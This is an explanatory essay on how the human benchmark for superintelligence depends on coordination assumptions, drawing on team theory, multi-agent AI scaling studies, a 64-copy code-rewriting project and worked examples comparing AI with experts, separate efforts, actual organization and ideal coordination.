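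Some people already call firms superintelligent because they outperform individuals at so many things. Bostrom's terminology excludes them. According to AISafety.info, he uses "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller minds, but only for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups. One participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion objected that this changes the standard, because superintelligence usually means greatly outperforming an individual. The participant argued that if something important happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, one would expect something similar when an organization reaches it.

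Another participant replied that humanity is obviously superintelligent compared with any one person, but that Bostrom is mainly interested in a system from outside humanity that could vastly outperform all of it. Companies and countries have rivals of similar strength and seem unlikely to far surpass them all. This explains why Bostrom uses existing collectives as his benchmark, though that benchmark makes his term less useful for comparing an AI with a firm. It also means humanity might become a collective superintelligence just by organizing itself much better.

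### Does science waste most of its effort?

Phil Goetz, another participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion, thinks science has vast room for improvement. Europe in 1700 had fewer than 200 million people and a tiny fraction of the number of intellectuals alive today, yet it had Newton. Goetz estimates that the number of scientists grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Using four lists of significant advances, he found that advances per scientist fell by about the same factor, so the total hardly changed.

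Goetz blames the way science is organized. Researchers have time to read only so many papers, and they mostly read what others already cite, so good work in a large field can go unnoticed. Funding also doesn't reach the best projects efficiently. If important advances grew in proportion to the number of scientists and the amount of funding, he says, there might be a million times as many each year.

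Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the first experiments, which led to a Nobel Prize, researchers put a piece of graphene on a base, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. A few years later, the clearest route to a publishable paper was to place boron nitride between two sheets of graphene without letting them touch, position the wires exactly, and then destroy the base underneath while leaving every surface clean. The same participant asked whether science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Goetz's figures imply that it would, which is hard to believe.

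Goetz answered that the lack of easy discoveries explains only why earlier scientists are more famous than later ones. His own account, in which attention goes to people who already have it, also explains why a few scientists in any period get most of the fame. He added that when problems become too hard, researchers can build better tools until progress is worthwhile again.

Goetz's count of advances is the weakest part of the case. He remarks that people tend to pick the most impressive achievement of each generation and call whoever did it an Einstein. If the people who compile lists of great discoveries do the same, the totals will stay level no matter how much science produces. His figures also don't support a millionfold gain, because reversing a fall by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 would produce a gain of only the same factor. The other side has little hard evidence either. One participant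 who favoured the easy-discoveries explanation admitted that all the proposed explanations fit the observed facts and that no readily available data can distinguish between them.

The dispute matters a great deal for comparisons with AI. If Goetz is right, an AI could outperform science as it is organized while achieving less than a thousandth of what the same scientists could achieve if they were better organized. If the easy discoveries have gone, better organization would help much less, and the AI would face the same difficult problems. Some of these would take it as long as they take people, such as learning a drug's long-term effects, which requires following patients for years.

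## What could humanity do with ideal coordination?

How much science could gain from better organization depends on what the organizer may change. Faster email wouldn't persuade rival laboratories to share their data, and laboratories that shared everything might still all chase the same result. "Perfect communication" is an incomplete name for ideal coordination because it leaves out the shared goal and the division of work. It can also suggest two further assumptions, that people act on messages without delay and that they can take in any number of them. Each assumption would help the search for the missing dog in a different way.

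| Assumption | What it adds to the search |
|---|---|
| A shared goal | All ten thousand people look, instead of a few dozen |
| The best assignment of people | Each person covers a different area, and someone who knows the railway cutting goes there |
| Free communication | Anyone can report a sighting to everyone else at no cost |
| No delay | The searchers change direction the moment someone sees the dog |
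| Unlimited capacity to absorb messages | Every searcher can follow ten thousand reports at once |

A town with good organizers could come close to having a shared goal, a sensible assignment of tasks and free communication. But nobody can follow ten thousand reports at once, so assuming unlimited capacity changes the people as well as how they work together.

### What a shared goal adds

According to *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011), organizations face two sets of obstacles. Their members may want different things, and even members who share a goal must spend time and energy exchanging information and making joint decisions.

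Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner began to develop in the 1950s, studies the problems that remain when people share the same interests. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. The economist Groves notes that a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest.

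In the basic model, x is the state of the world. Member i sees only a signal yᵢ, which may reveal little about x, and follows a rule that turns each possible signal into an action aᵢ. The whole team then receives a single payoff,

ω(x, a₁, …, aₙ),

and every member wants its average to be as high as possible.

Garicano and Prat describe a version by Dessein and Santos that shows how much a team can lose when its members agree on everything except the facts. Suppose ten people organize a music festival, each in charge of one job. They expect 1,000 visitors, but the person who lays out the site learns that 1,500 will come. The site should fit the visitors, and the other nine people's food, toilets and parking should fit the site. Every mismatch costs its square, with equal weight. If her message reaches each colleague with probability p, and a colleague who hears nothing prepares for 1,000,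 she should lay out a site for

1,000 + 500 / (1 + 9(1 − p))

visitors. If no message gets through, that comes to 1,050, because a large site with too few toilets is worse than a small one. If nine messages in ten get through, she should plan for about 1,260. Only when she can be sure that everyone hears her should she plan for all 1,500. Nobody in the example is lazy or selfish at any value of p.

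People with a shared goal can also settle on a poor plan. If ten engineers all measure in inches, one who switches to centimetres makes things worse, even if the team would be better off if everyone switched. Garicano and Prat point out that no member can improve on the best plan by changing alone, but that this can also be true of worse plans unless the payoff has a particular mathematical shape.

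### What the best assignment adds

Radner treats who should decide what, and with what information, as a separate question from how each person should then decide. People who share a goal and tell each other everything may still be assigned the wrong jobs.

Garicano and Prat review results showing that when people's actions have to match, as in an army, a team does best with members who see the world alike. A team that is searching for something does better with members who see the world differently, because their mistakes don't coincide. A coordinator could therefore avoid much of the duplication that holds back separate efforts by spreading eight billion people over every approach that anyone has thought of, though approaches nobody has thought of would remain untried.

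The best structure also depends on whether it is worse to approve a bad project or reject a good one. In a model by Sah and Stiglitz, two people review a project. Suppose each approves 70% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, independently of the other. If one approval is enough, 91% of good projects go ahead, but so do 36% of bad ones. If both reviewers must approve, the figures drop to 49% and 4%. An ideal coordinator would require one approval for a cheap experiment and two for a nuclear power station. Garicano and Prat use the model to explain why established firms innovate so little. In their account, these firms protect their reputations with many layers of approval and lose good projects as a result.

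### What free communication adds

The computer scientists Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, add messages to team theory and let the team act repeatedly. Each agent observes something, sends a message, hears from the others and then acts, and all of them receive the same reward. Communication is "free" when messages don't reduce that reward. Pynadath and Tambe also assume, as a first step, that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that every agent remembers everything it has seen and heard.

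Under these assumptions, agents can never do better by withholding information than by telling each other everything they observe. Suppose a team whose members keep quiet, or even lie, achieves a certain score. If they shared everything instead, they could work out what each member would have known without full sharing, and act as they would have acted then. They would get the same score, and might be able to use the extra information to do better.

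A team with free communication is equivalent to one decision-maker who has everyone's observations and controls everyone's actions. In general, deciding whether a team can reach a given score is NEXP-complete, which means that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Free communication makes the problem easier. It becomes PSPACE-complete, the same class as planning for a single agent who sees only part of its surroundings. Most computer scientists believe that this is also too hard to solve quickly in every case, though nobody has proved it. If the team's pooled observations always reveal the full state of the world, a fast method exists.

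The equivalent decision-maker can do more than an ordinary person with excellent communication, because it follows the best possible plan however hard that plan is to find. In effect, its thinking takes no time or effort. This matters little in the search for the dog, because the plan can depend only on what somebody has observed, so it can't send a searcher straight to a dog that nobody has seen. But a mathematical proof doesn't depend on observing anything, so the best plan for producing one is to write it down. If ideal coordination included effortless, instant thinking, humanity would immediately solve every mathematical problem that has a solution, and no AI could beat it. For the benchmark to be a comparison with people, they have to do the thinking themselves, including the planning.

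### How much people can take in

Free channels don't help anyone listen faster. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that human languages convey about 39 bits of information per second on average, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary from CNRS, the French national research organization, ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud. The researchers then multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable, which ranged from 5 to 8 bits and was lower in languages that people speak faster.

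The study measured how people speak, so 39 bits per second isn't a proven limit on how fast they can understand. CNRS suggests only that it may be an optimal rate for the brain. Many people also read faster than they listen, though not thousands of times faster.

At this rate, one second of speech holds five to eight syllables. Listening to one second from each of the world's 8.3 billion people would take 263 years without sleep. Even in a firm of 50,000, hearing one minute from every colleague would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Pynadath and Tambe mention their model could include the burden of taking in messages, but they leave it out.

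People can also receive a message without understanding it. Garicano and Prat discuss the technical vocabularies that firms develop, which make conversation within a department precise but which outsiders can't follow. A common vocabulary lets departments talk to each other, but each then has to describe its own work more vaguely. A chemist and a chip designer would still face this choice even if they could contact each other effortlessly.

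Computers have much less trouble taking in and sharing information. Genewein and colleagues point out that current language models can take in several books in seconds, and that identical copies of an AI can share what they learn directly, while people have to compress their knowledge into words and lose some of it. Giving humans unlimited capacity would therefore give them one of AI's main advantages. If the comparison is with what the same people could achieve, their ability to listen and remember has to stay as it is.

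### How long it takes to combine results

Turning many reports into one answer takes time, even if everybody listens to only a few others. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) treats managers as information processors with limited capacity and looks for the arrangements that use the fewest managers and cause the least delay. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) explains Radner's fastest design for choosing the best of many options.

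Suppose 32 people have to choose among 1,024 proposals, and it takes an hour to read one and compare it with the best so far. Each person reads 32 proposals and keeps a favourite. Half of them then pass their favourites to the other half, who compare them with their own, and the people who have passed theirs on drop out. After five such rounds one proposal remains. With N proposals and P people, the process takes

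N/P + log₂P

hours, which here is 37. If 32 people instead sent their favourites to a boss who did nothing until they arrived, the work would take 64 hours. Radner's design is faster because the people at the top start by reading proposals like everyone else.

Additional people help less and less. With 1,024 readers, one for each proposal, the choice still takes 11 hours because ten rounds of comparison remain. But the delay grows slowly as the number of proposals rises. If all 8.3 billion people each submitted a proposal and helped compare them, they would finish in 34 hours. That is quick enough for choosing a bridge, but the same process would be too slow for a timed chess move, since it would take nearly six minutes at ten seconds per comparison.

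The formula applies only where people can combine partial results in any order, as in adding numbers or finding the largest, which isn't the case in designing a chip. The formula also assumes that nobody makes mistakes. In Schulte and Grüner's model, each manager picks the worse of two options with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, the best of 8.3 billion proposals would win all 33 of its comparisons about 72% of the time. If it is 10%, the best proposal would win only about 3% of the time, though the winner would probably still be good. Slower reporting lines wouldn't help by themselves, since Radner's design was also more accurate than the two slower hierarchies that Schulte and Grüner tested. The coordinator could have several people check each comparison, but that would take more people or time.

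Delay does more damage when circumstances change in the meantime. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) finds that size helps an organization spread its risks and share information and costs, but that processing delays leave it using less recent information. A coordinator who waited for every report about a flood would send boats based on outdated information about where people were stranded.

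### Why ideal coordination sets the highest bar

Despite these limits, ideal coordination can never score below separate efforts or actual organization, provided that the comparison is fair. Take a fixed group of people with fixed tools, a fixed amount of time and one way of scoring the result. Let M be the set of all the arrangements those people could follow, where an arrangement specifies who does what and who tells whom what. Let V(m) be the average score that arrangement m would produce. Ideal coordination achieves the highest score available:

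V* = max V(m), over every m in M.

The arrangements in M include working apart (s) and the way people work now (a). V* is the maximum value over all arrangements in M, so V* ≥ V(s) and V* ≥ V(a). People with a shared goal could even keep bidding against one another in markets, if that were the best way to decide who should have what.

The proof is short because its conditions assume most of what it needs, and those conditions are easy to break by accident. An ideally coordinated team of 50,000 can lose to the other eight billion people at clearing snow, because the two groups are made up of different people. A team with old tools can lose to existing firms with new ones. Time is a less obvious problem. Boeing has spent decades training people and learning how to build aircraft, so an ideal team that starts as a crowd of strangers may lose to it over a short period. For the proof to hold,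 the coordinator must be able to start with Boeing as it stands.

The goal has to be the same too. If every chemist worked on one drug, they might well find it sooner, but the total number of new drugs could fall. Process losses (the shortfall from what a group's members could achieve together) make sense only for a particular goal, and existing institutions serve many goals.

Two further conditions are needed because handling information takes time and effort. First, separate workers must not get help with choosing the best attempt that coordinated workers lack. If a judge always finds the best attempt for the separate workers, while the coordinated ones must compare proposals themselves, the coordinated ones can lose. Second, the coordinator must be allowed to leave people out. If everyone had to contribute to every decision, adding people could make decisions later and worse, through the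 delays that Van Zandt and Radner describe.

Finally, the inequality applies to average scores, so a lone amateur may still find by luck a proof that a well-organized team misses.

### Google DeepMind's version

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., June 2026, later revised) comes closer than most writing to specifying an ideally coordinated group to compare AI against. It defines ASI as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A footnote defines the comparison as "the best that a large and well-coordinated group of humans" could hypothetically achieve. The group may recruit from the entire human population, and it may succeed through its best individual or through a team of the optimal size.

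This amounts to ideal coordination, though Genewein and colleagues don't use the term. The mention of the best individual covers tasks that can't be divided among people, such as choosing a chess move. They set the bar high partly because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, and with a lower bar they would have to decide whether to treat it as an individual or a group. A system that only equals human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between ASI and AGI, which they use to mean AI at roughly the level of the median person.

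Another problem with a bar based on human performance is that it rises as better technology and education make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues observe that, in the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and using it. An ideally coordinated humanity with unlimited time would presumably do that, and then no machine could outperform it.

They therefore add a minimum requirement that an ASI reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artifacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. They compare such a group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. The ASI must also be perhaps 10 or more times faster, so it would have at most about a year to do what takes the experts ten.

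Genewein and colleagues state, without much argument, that such a group could not build an ASI first. They are probably right. The real world started with the same technology in 2010, had a whole chip industry to improve it, and did not have an ASI by 2020. The claim would be much less certain with a later starting date. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Tens of thousands of experts who could build on systems like that for ten years might get much further.

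For some tasks, the minimum is lower than the footnote's standard. The optimal group for an additive task, such as transcription, is everyone. If 50,000 people all transcribed parish registers as fast as the world's fastest transcriber, they would finish 20 million entries a day, while everyone alive, at the average rate, would finish 415 billion. The minimum can also be lower than what humanity already achieves, because the hypothetical experts have older tools. Biologists today can look up protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold that a large team with the methods of 2010 could not have determined in ten years. An AI could surpass the hypothetical experts at determining protein structures and still be behind ordinary biologists. The proof that ideal coordination is the highest reading doesn't rule this out, since the two groups differ in both membership and tools.

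Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition called "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They measure performance by a general intelligence score, based on an average over all the tasks a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. A system meets this definition only if people can add almost nothing to its performance, which is usually harder than beating them in a contest. For some years after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, a human and a computer together could still beat a computer playing alone.

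The authors reject this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher bar than their own, possibly much higher if people can use AI to amplify their abilities far beyond the level at which ASI begins. It also encourages the common mistake of treating people as obsolete once they can no longer contribute any cognitive work. They would be far from obsolete, because someone would still have to use the ASI to produce things that humans find useful and worthwhile. This second reason is more an objection to the name than to the test.

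The test also depends on how well the humans and the system work together. If they coordinate ideally, adding people can't lower the score, because the system can always ignore them. But if they coordinate badly, people may contribute nothing only because nobody has worked out how to use their help, and the system would pass as an ASI as a result.

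## What else must be fixed before the comparison means anything?

Specifying how the humans coordinate isn't enough to determine who wins. In the parish-register example, everyone alive, working together with ideal coordination, can transcribe 415 billion entries a day, and one copy of the AI can transcribe 400,000. Suppose the supply of registers is endless. The AI's abilities and the humans' coordination are the same in every row of this table, but the winner changes.

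| Terms of the contest | People, entries a day | AI, entries a day | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the AI | 415 billion | 400,000 | People |
| One copy, with a one-week deadline | 100,000 | 400,000 | AI |
| Two million copies | 415 billion | 800 billion | AI |
| Two million copies, but money to run only 500,000 | 415 billion | 200 billion | People |
| Two million copies, against people with software that drafts each entry | 4,150 billion | 800 billion | People |

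The deadline helps the AI because at the start only the 2,000 volunteers can read old handwriting, and everyone else takes a week to learn. The drafting software makes each person ten times as fast.

### How many copies count as one AI?

People who debate the risks of AI have suggested counting as one AI a single chain of reasoning, everything that one person or company owns, everything that runs the same code, or everything that pursues the same goal. Some of them argue that copies that coordinate well should be assessed together. If they're right, the choice of definition matters less than how well the copies can work together.

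In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that could run as millions of copies. Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could do unrelated tasks or work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". Amodei is specific about their number, skill and speed, but he leaves their organization almost as vague as "all of humanity combined" does. If they collaborated like humans, they would presumably lose some of their output to poor coordination.

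Genewein and colleagues calculate that if recent trends in hardware, spending and algorithms lasted another ten years, effective computing power would grow by a factor of ten billion. A developer who can run one copy of an AI today could then run more copies of it than there are people. The researchers warn that the trends may not last, and that more advanced systems might need much more computing power per copy.

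### Do copies work well together?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on six sets of tasks, giving a team the same total computing budget as a single agent. (An agent is an AI model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser.) At financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than single agents, because one member could read company filings while another followed the news. At planning tasks from the game *Minecraft*, every type of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts it. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe takes no time and every member could already see the inventory. On average, over all tasks and types of team,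 teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

The 70% loss came from agents that never communicated. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them, so these teams did worse than separate workers would if a judge picked the best attempt. Kim and colleagues also used models from 2025 or earlier, in groups of at most nine.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tried much larger groups. They gave copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, 12 hours for tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips, where a program could score every attempt. On 10 of 12 tasks, ten teams of ten copies beat 100 copies working separately. They also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

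The logo competition helps to explain why. If results follow a bell curve, the best attempt from 100 separate copies will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above their average, and the best from ten teams about 1.5 above theirs. So if the spread is the same, the teams win when working together raises the average by more than about one standard deviation. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it gets no such gain, and its average may be no higher than a small team's. On all four tasks, the score fell when the team grew from 64 copies to 100, so AI teams evidently have process losses too. With ideal coordination the score could not have fallen, because the extra 36 copies could have done nothing.

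Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, estimate how many independent agents a team of N is worth with the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is 0 if the agents answer independently and 1 if they always agree. On hard multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.97 before the copies had seen one another's answers, which makes 30 copies worth about one. On arithmetic problems, 30 copies that only rechecked their own work were worth about six, but 30 that read one another's answers were worth fewer than two. Mixing different models helped, whereas changing how the copies communicated didn't. These were mostly small models answering short questions, and the formula measures the variety of their answers, not their accuracy. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat a million copies as a million independent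 attempts at a search task.

How much shared mistakes matter depends on how well a single copy could do with more time to think. Suppose each copy fails 20% of the time, and in a quarter of cases all the copies succeed or fail together. Then the chance that they all fail can't drop below 5%, however many copies there are. By a rule in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), enough parallel attempts will still beat a single copy that fails more than 5% of the time after all the thinking it can usefully do. The same paper mentions a system that split a million-step task into single steps and completed it without an error, which no single agent has come close to doing.

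Even if a benchmark assumes ideal coordination for humans, it makes more sense to score the AI on what its copies achieve in the best arrangement anyone has found. The two sides play different roles in the comparison, since humanity's best possible performance is the standard and the question is whether the AI can meet it. If the copies were also assumed to coordinate ideally, the test would compare two performances that nobody has seen. Finding the best arrangement may take human help, which the benchmark should mention. For example, Wang and colleagues chose the sizes of their teams of copies themselves, and the best size was ten on three tasks and fifty on the fourth. When they put one copy in charge of assigning the work, the teams did worse.

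### Sixty-four copies rewrite a program

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives a detailed account of copies working together on a real project. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, and wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. He used about 50 automated workflows of Anthropic's model Claude, with about 64 copies running at once, and finished in 11 days. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the estimate is his own.)

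Whether Claude beat the engineers depends on how many copies count. Sixty-four copies running day and night for 11 days put in about 16,900 hours, while three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000 in a year. The 64 copies were therefore about 33 times faster than the three engineers. One copy doing all the work at the same rate would have needed almost two years, which is faster than one engineer, who would need three, but slower than three engineers, who would need one. These figures are rough because many of the copies were checking others' work, and a single copy might have needed less checking.

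The copies didn't coordinate well at first. Two minutes into the first full run, some were using commands that hid or erased changes others hadn't saved. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four working directories. He also had at least two copies review each piece of code without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, because he had found that a copy is biased towards its own code. In Pynadath and Tambe's model of free communication, agents never gain by withholding information, but withholding the writer's reasoning from the reviewers seems to have helped here.

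The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before Sumner adopted it. It still introduced 19 known faults, which have since been fixed.

### How much time and money does each side get?

If the work could be divided perfectly, 68 engineers instead of three, working eight-hour days, could have done those 6,000 hours of work in 11 days, and the world has far more programmers than that. In practice, most of them would need longer than 11 days just to learn the code. With a deadline of several years, the time they spent learning would hardly matter.

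A longer deadline can also favour people if the AI stops improving. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, classifying items in a network, a single copy scored 52.0 on average after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. People who kept improving for months could lose to such an AI over a day but beat it over a year. But developers can use the extra computing time in other ways. Two copies working together for six hours used the same computing time as one copy working for twelve, and scored 5.4 points more than a single copy.

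The comparison also needs a rule for whether an AI wins by producing the same result as humanity sooner. Genewein and colleagues' minimum standard requires the system to be both better and about ten times faster, so speed alone isn't enough. It may be simpler to set a deadline and compare what each side has produced by then. A faster AI would benefit whenever there was more useful work to do, but if both sides had finished the same proof by the deadline, they would tie. Speed would help less in a drug trial because, as Amodei acknowledges, the physical world can limit how fast an AI gets anything done.

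The budget can also reverse a result. *PACE* (2026) re-examines a comparison by Tran and Kiela in which AI systems answered questions that required several steps of reasoning. The budget was the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a system could use for thinking. With 100 tokens, a group of debating agents scored about 8 percentage points higher than a single agent. With 500, the single agent led by about one point, and with 1,000 to 10,000 it led by two to four. The result at 100 tokens is the least reliable because the limit cut off both systems' reasoning.

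Teams of agents often look better than single agents partly because they use more computing power. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found that teams beat single agents at long programming tasks but cost three to seven times as much. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team that included a planner tied with a single agent even when the team had two to three times the computing power. Bigger teams can also become less efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents.

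The comparison also depends on whether the limit is on copies or on dollars. Wang and colleagues compared their small model with a much stronger one, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. One agent running the stronger model beat a team of ten running the small one. But eight such teams cost about the same as five of the stronger agents and did slightly better, scoring 52.0 points out of 100 against 47.9. A test of whether AI can beat humanity would therefore have to use different systems depending on the limit.

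Matching budgets is hard to imagine for humanity as a whole. Sumner's project cost about $165,000, or roughly $10 for each hour a copy ran. At that price, running one copy for every person alive would cost about $80 billion an hour, if enough computers existed. A benchmark that includes everyone while limiting the AI to one company's computers may be reasonable, but it measures something different from one that gives both sides the same budget.

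Computing prices also change. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. So an AI that loses under a fixed budget now could win later without becoming more capable.

### Which people, with which tools?

People also improve, and participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether his baselines should stay at their 2014 levels. One pointed out that if better tools or institutions made humanity more capable, a system would later reach the "crossover", the point where its own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. The threshold for strong superintelligence would stay the same, so an AI might reach it before the crossover.

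Suppose humanity's combined capability was 100 in 2014, on an arbitrary scale, and strong superintelligence starts at 1,000. If better tools later raise humanity to 2,000, an AI at 1,500 will be strongly superintelligent by the 2014 standard but less capable than its human contemporaries combined.

Another participant wanted all the lines to rise, including the one for strong superintelligence. He argued that people would come to take their new tools for granted, and that a team using many narrow AI tools might reach what people in 2014 would have called strong superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of the human baseline gives this some support, because it includes the technical aids "currently available" in developed countries, which change over time.

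Fixed lines let us compare forecasts made in different years, and they prevent a forecast from failing just because people bought better software. But they become harder to test against over time. By 2040 it will be difficult to find an engineer who works as engineers did in 2014, and even one who gave up every newer tool would still know what people had learned by using those tools. Rising lines are easier to test against and closer to any real contest, in which people would use whatever tools they had.

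The greatest difficulty comes when the new tools are AI systems. If people may use the system being tested, ideal coordination means they can always copy its answer, so the system can at best tie with them. Excluding that system but allowing older ones avoids this, but the benchmark then gets harder with every release. An AI could be far ahead of people working unaided but only slightly ahead of people using last year's model.

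Sumner's project is hard to classify for the same reason. Claude wrote the code, but Sumner spent three hours working out the translation rules with it, watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when something went wrong. The project counts as a programmer doing in 11 days what would once have taken a small team a year if people may use AI, and as an AI project that needed a human manager if they may not.

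A benchmark could instead allow people any tool released before a stated date. Sumner's estimate of a year is for engineers working by hand, roughly as they would have in 2014. With a cutoff of January 2026, the three engineers could have used earlier versions of Claude and might have finished much sooner.

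## Which tasks must an AI win under each reading, and by how much?

Even after a benchmark fixes the deadline, budget and tools, how well an AI must do still depends on how people coordinate, much more for some tasks than for others. Four examples, one for each kind of task, show the range. They use invented numbers and assume that people have no help from AI.

### Translating letters

A million people each have a box of old family letters to translate. The average person manages one letter a day, and the best translator manages five. If everyone works separately, they translate a million letters a day, which is 200,000 times what the best translator does. Ideal coordination gives the same figure, because everyone already has their own box and there is nothing to rearrange. (A coordinator might raise it by teaching people the best translator's methods, but suppose there isn't time.)

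In practice, translation agencies employ a tenth of these people and lose a fifth of their effort to meetings, invoices and accidental duplicate translations. They translate 80,000 letters a day, or 16,000 times the best translator's output. Most of the shortfall comes from employing so few people, since agencies that wasted no effort would still translate only 100,000 letters a day.

### Finding a proof

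The best mathematician in a field has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem within a year, and 10,000 others have a 0.01% chance each. If they all try separately, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰,

or about 64%. The best mathematician hardly affects this figure, which would be about 63% without her.

As mathematics is organized, most of the others work on different problems. If only the best mathematician and 19 others try, the chance falls to about 1.2%, little more than hers alone. If she is busy too and 20 of the others try, it falls to 0.2%. An AI with a 0.5% chance would then outperform humanity as it is organized, although the best mathematician would be twice as likely as the AI to succeed if she spent the year on the problem. This can happen only on the actual-organization reading, because she is always available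 on the other two.

With ideal coordination, the chance is at least 64%, since a coordinator could leave everyone to work alone. It would be higher if people could build on each other's partial results. For example, if that doubled each person's chance, the combined chance would be about 87%.

How far this exceeds the best expert depends on the measure. A 64% chance is 64 times her 1%, and no group could be more than 100 times as likely to succeed as she is, because no chance exceeds 100%. Speed can differ by any factor. If the chances stay the same every year, she would need about 100 years on average, and everyone working separately would need about one. If sharing results doubled each person's chance, they would need about six months, which is about 200 times faster than she is.

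### Making a chip

Developing a new type of chip requires specialists in optics, chemistry, circuit design and many other fields, so neither the best expert nor any number of people working separately can do it. The bar for an AI can't be set as a multiple of the best expert's performance, because she would produce no chip alone.

Existing firms make the chip in ten years. If waiting and duplicated work account for four of those years, the job would take six with ideal coordination. An AI that took fifty years would beat the best expert and everyone working separately, but no chip firm would want it, because existing firms already make the chip in a fifth of the time.

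Some of the remaining six years may be impossible to save. If building the factory and running the tests takes at least three years, even a system that thought instantly would need those three years, so it could be at most twice as fast as an ideally coordinated industry. No system could then have the tenfold speed advantage that Genewein and colleagues ask for. Perhaps this task is one of the exceptions that their phrase "virtually all tasks" allows.

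### Choosing a chess move

With ten seconds for each position, the best chess player finds the strongest move in 80 positions out of 100. If everyone plays separately and humanity is given its best member's score, that score is also 80. Among a million players, somebody would probably find the strongest move in nearly every position, but nobody would have time to work out who had found it.

Actual organization does about as well, because tournaments already show who the strongest players are. It might score 79, since the selectors sometimes pick the second-best player. An ideal coordinator who gave the endgames to an endgame specialist might reach 82.

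### Which readings the same AI passes

The table gathers the results, with multiples of the best expert's performance in brackets. The last column adds an invented AI.

| Task | Best expert | Separate efforts | Actual organization | Ideal coordination | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters translated in a day | 5 | 1,000,000 (200,000×) | 80,000 (16,000×) | 1,000,000 (200,000×) | 200,000 |
| Chance of a proof within a year | 1% | 64% (64×) | 1.2% (1.2×) | 64% to 87% (64× to 87×) | 70% |
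| Years to make the chip | Never | Never | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Strongest chess moves out of 100 | 80 | 80 (1×) | 79 (about 1×) | 82 (about 1×) | 95 |

The AI beats both the best expert and humanity as it is organized at all four tasks. Against separate efforts, it loses at translation but wins the rest. Against ideal coordination, it wins at chess but loses at translation and the chip. The result for the proof depends on how much mathematicians gain from sharing partial results.

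Ideal coordination necessarily sets the highest bar in every row, but which of the other two readings sets a higher bar depends on the task. Separate efforts set a bar more than 12 times as high as actual organization for the letters and more than 50 times as high for the proof, but for the chip, making one at all is enough to beat separate efforts. A forecaster who wants the easier comparison therefore needs to know the tasks before choosing between these two readings.

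The largest multiple isn't necessarily the hardest to reach, either. Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, expects that the difficulty for AI will usually be doing a task at all, and that once a system can do it, it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. If he is right, AI could reach the bar of 200,000 times the best translator mainly by running more copies of a system that can already translate a letter. Running more copies wouldn't help a system make the chip if it doesn't understand optics.

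Beating every individual also doesn't guarantee beating a group. Greenblatt and Lifland point out in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that AI researchers who matched any individual human could still lose to a group because they think too much alike. If a thousand copies of an AI with a 2% chance of finding the proof all tried the same approach, their combined chance would still be 2%. That is twice the best mathematician's chance but far below the humans' combined 64% when they work separately.

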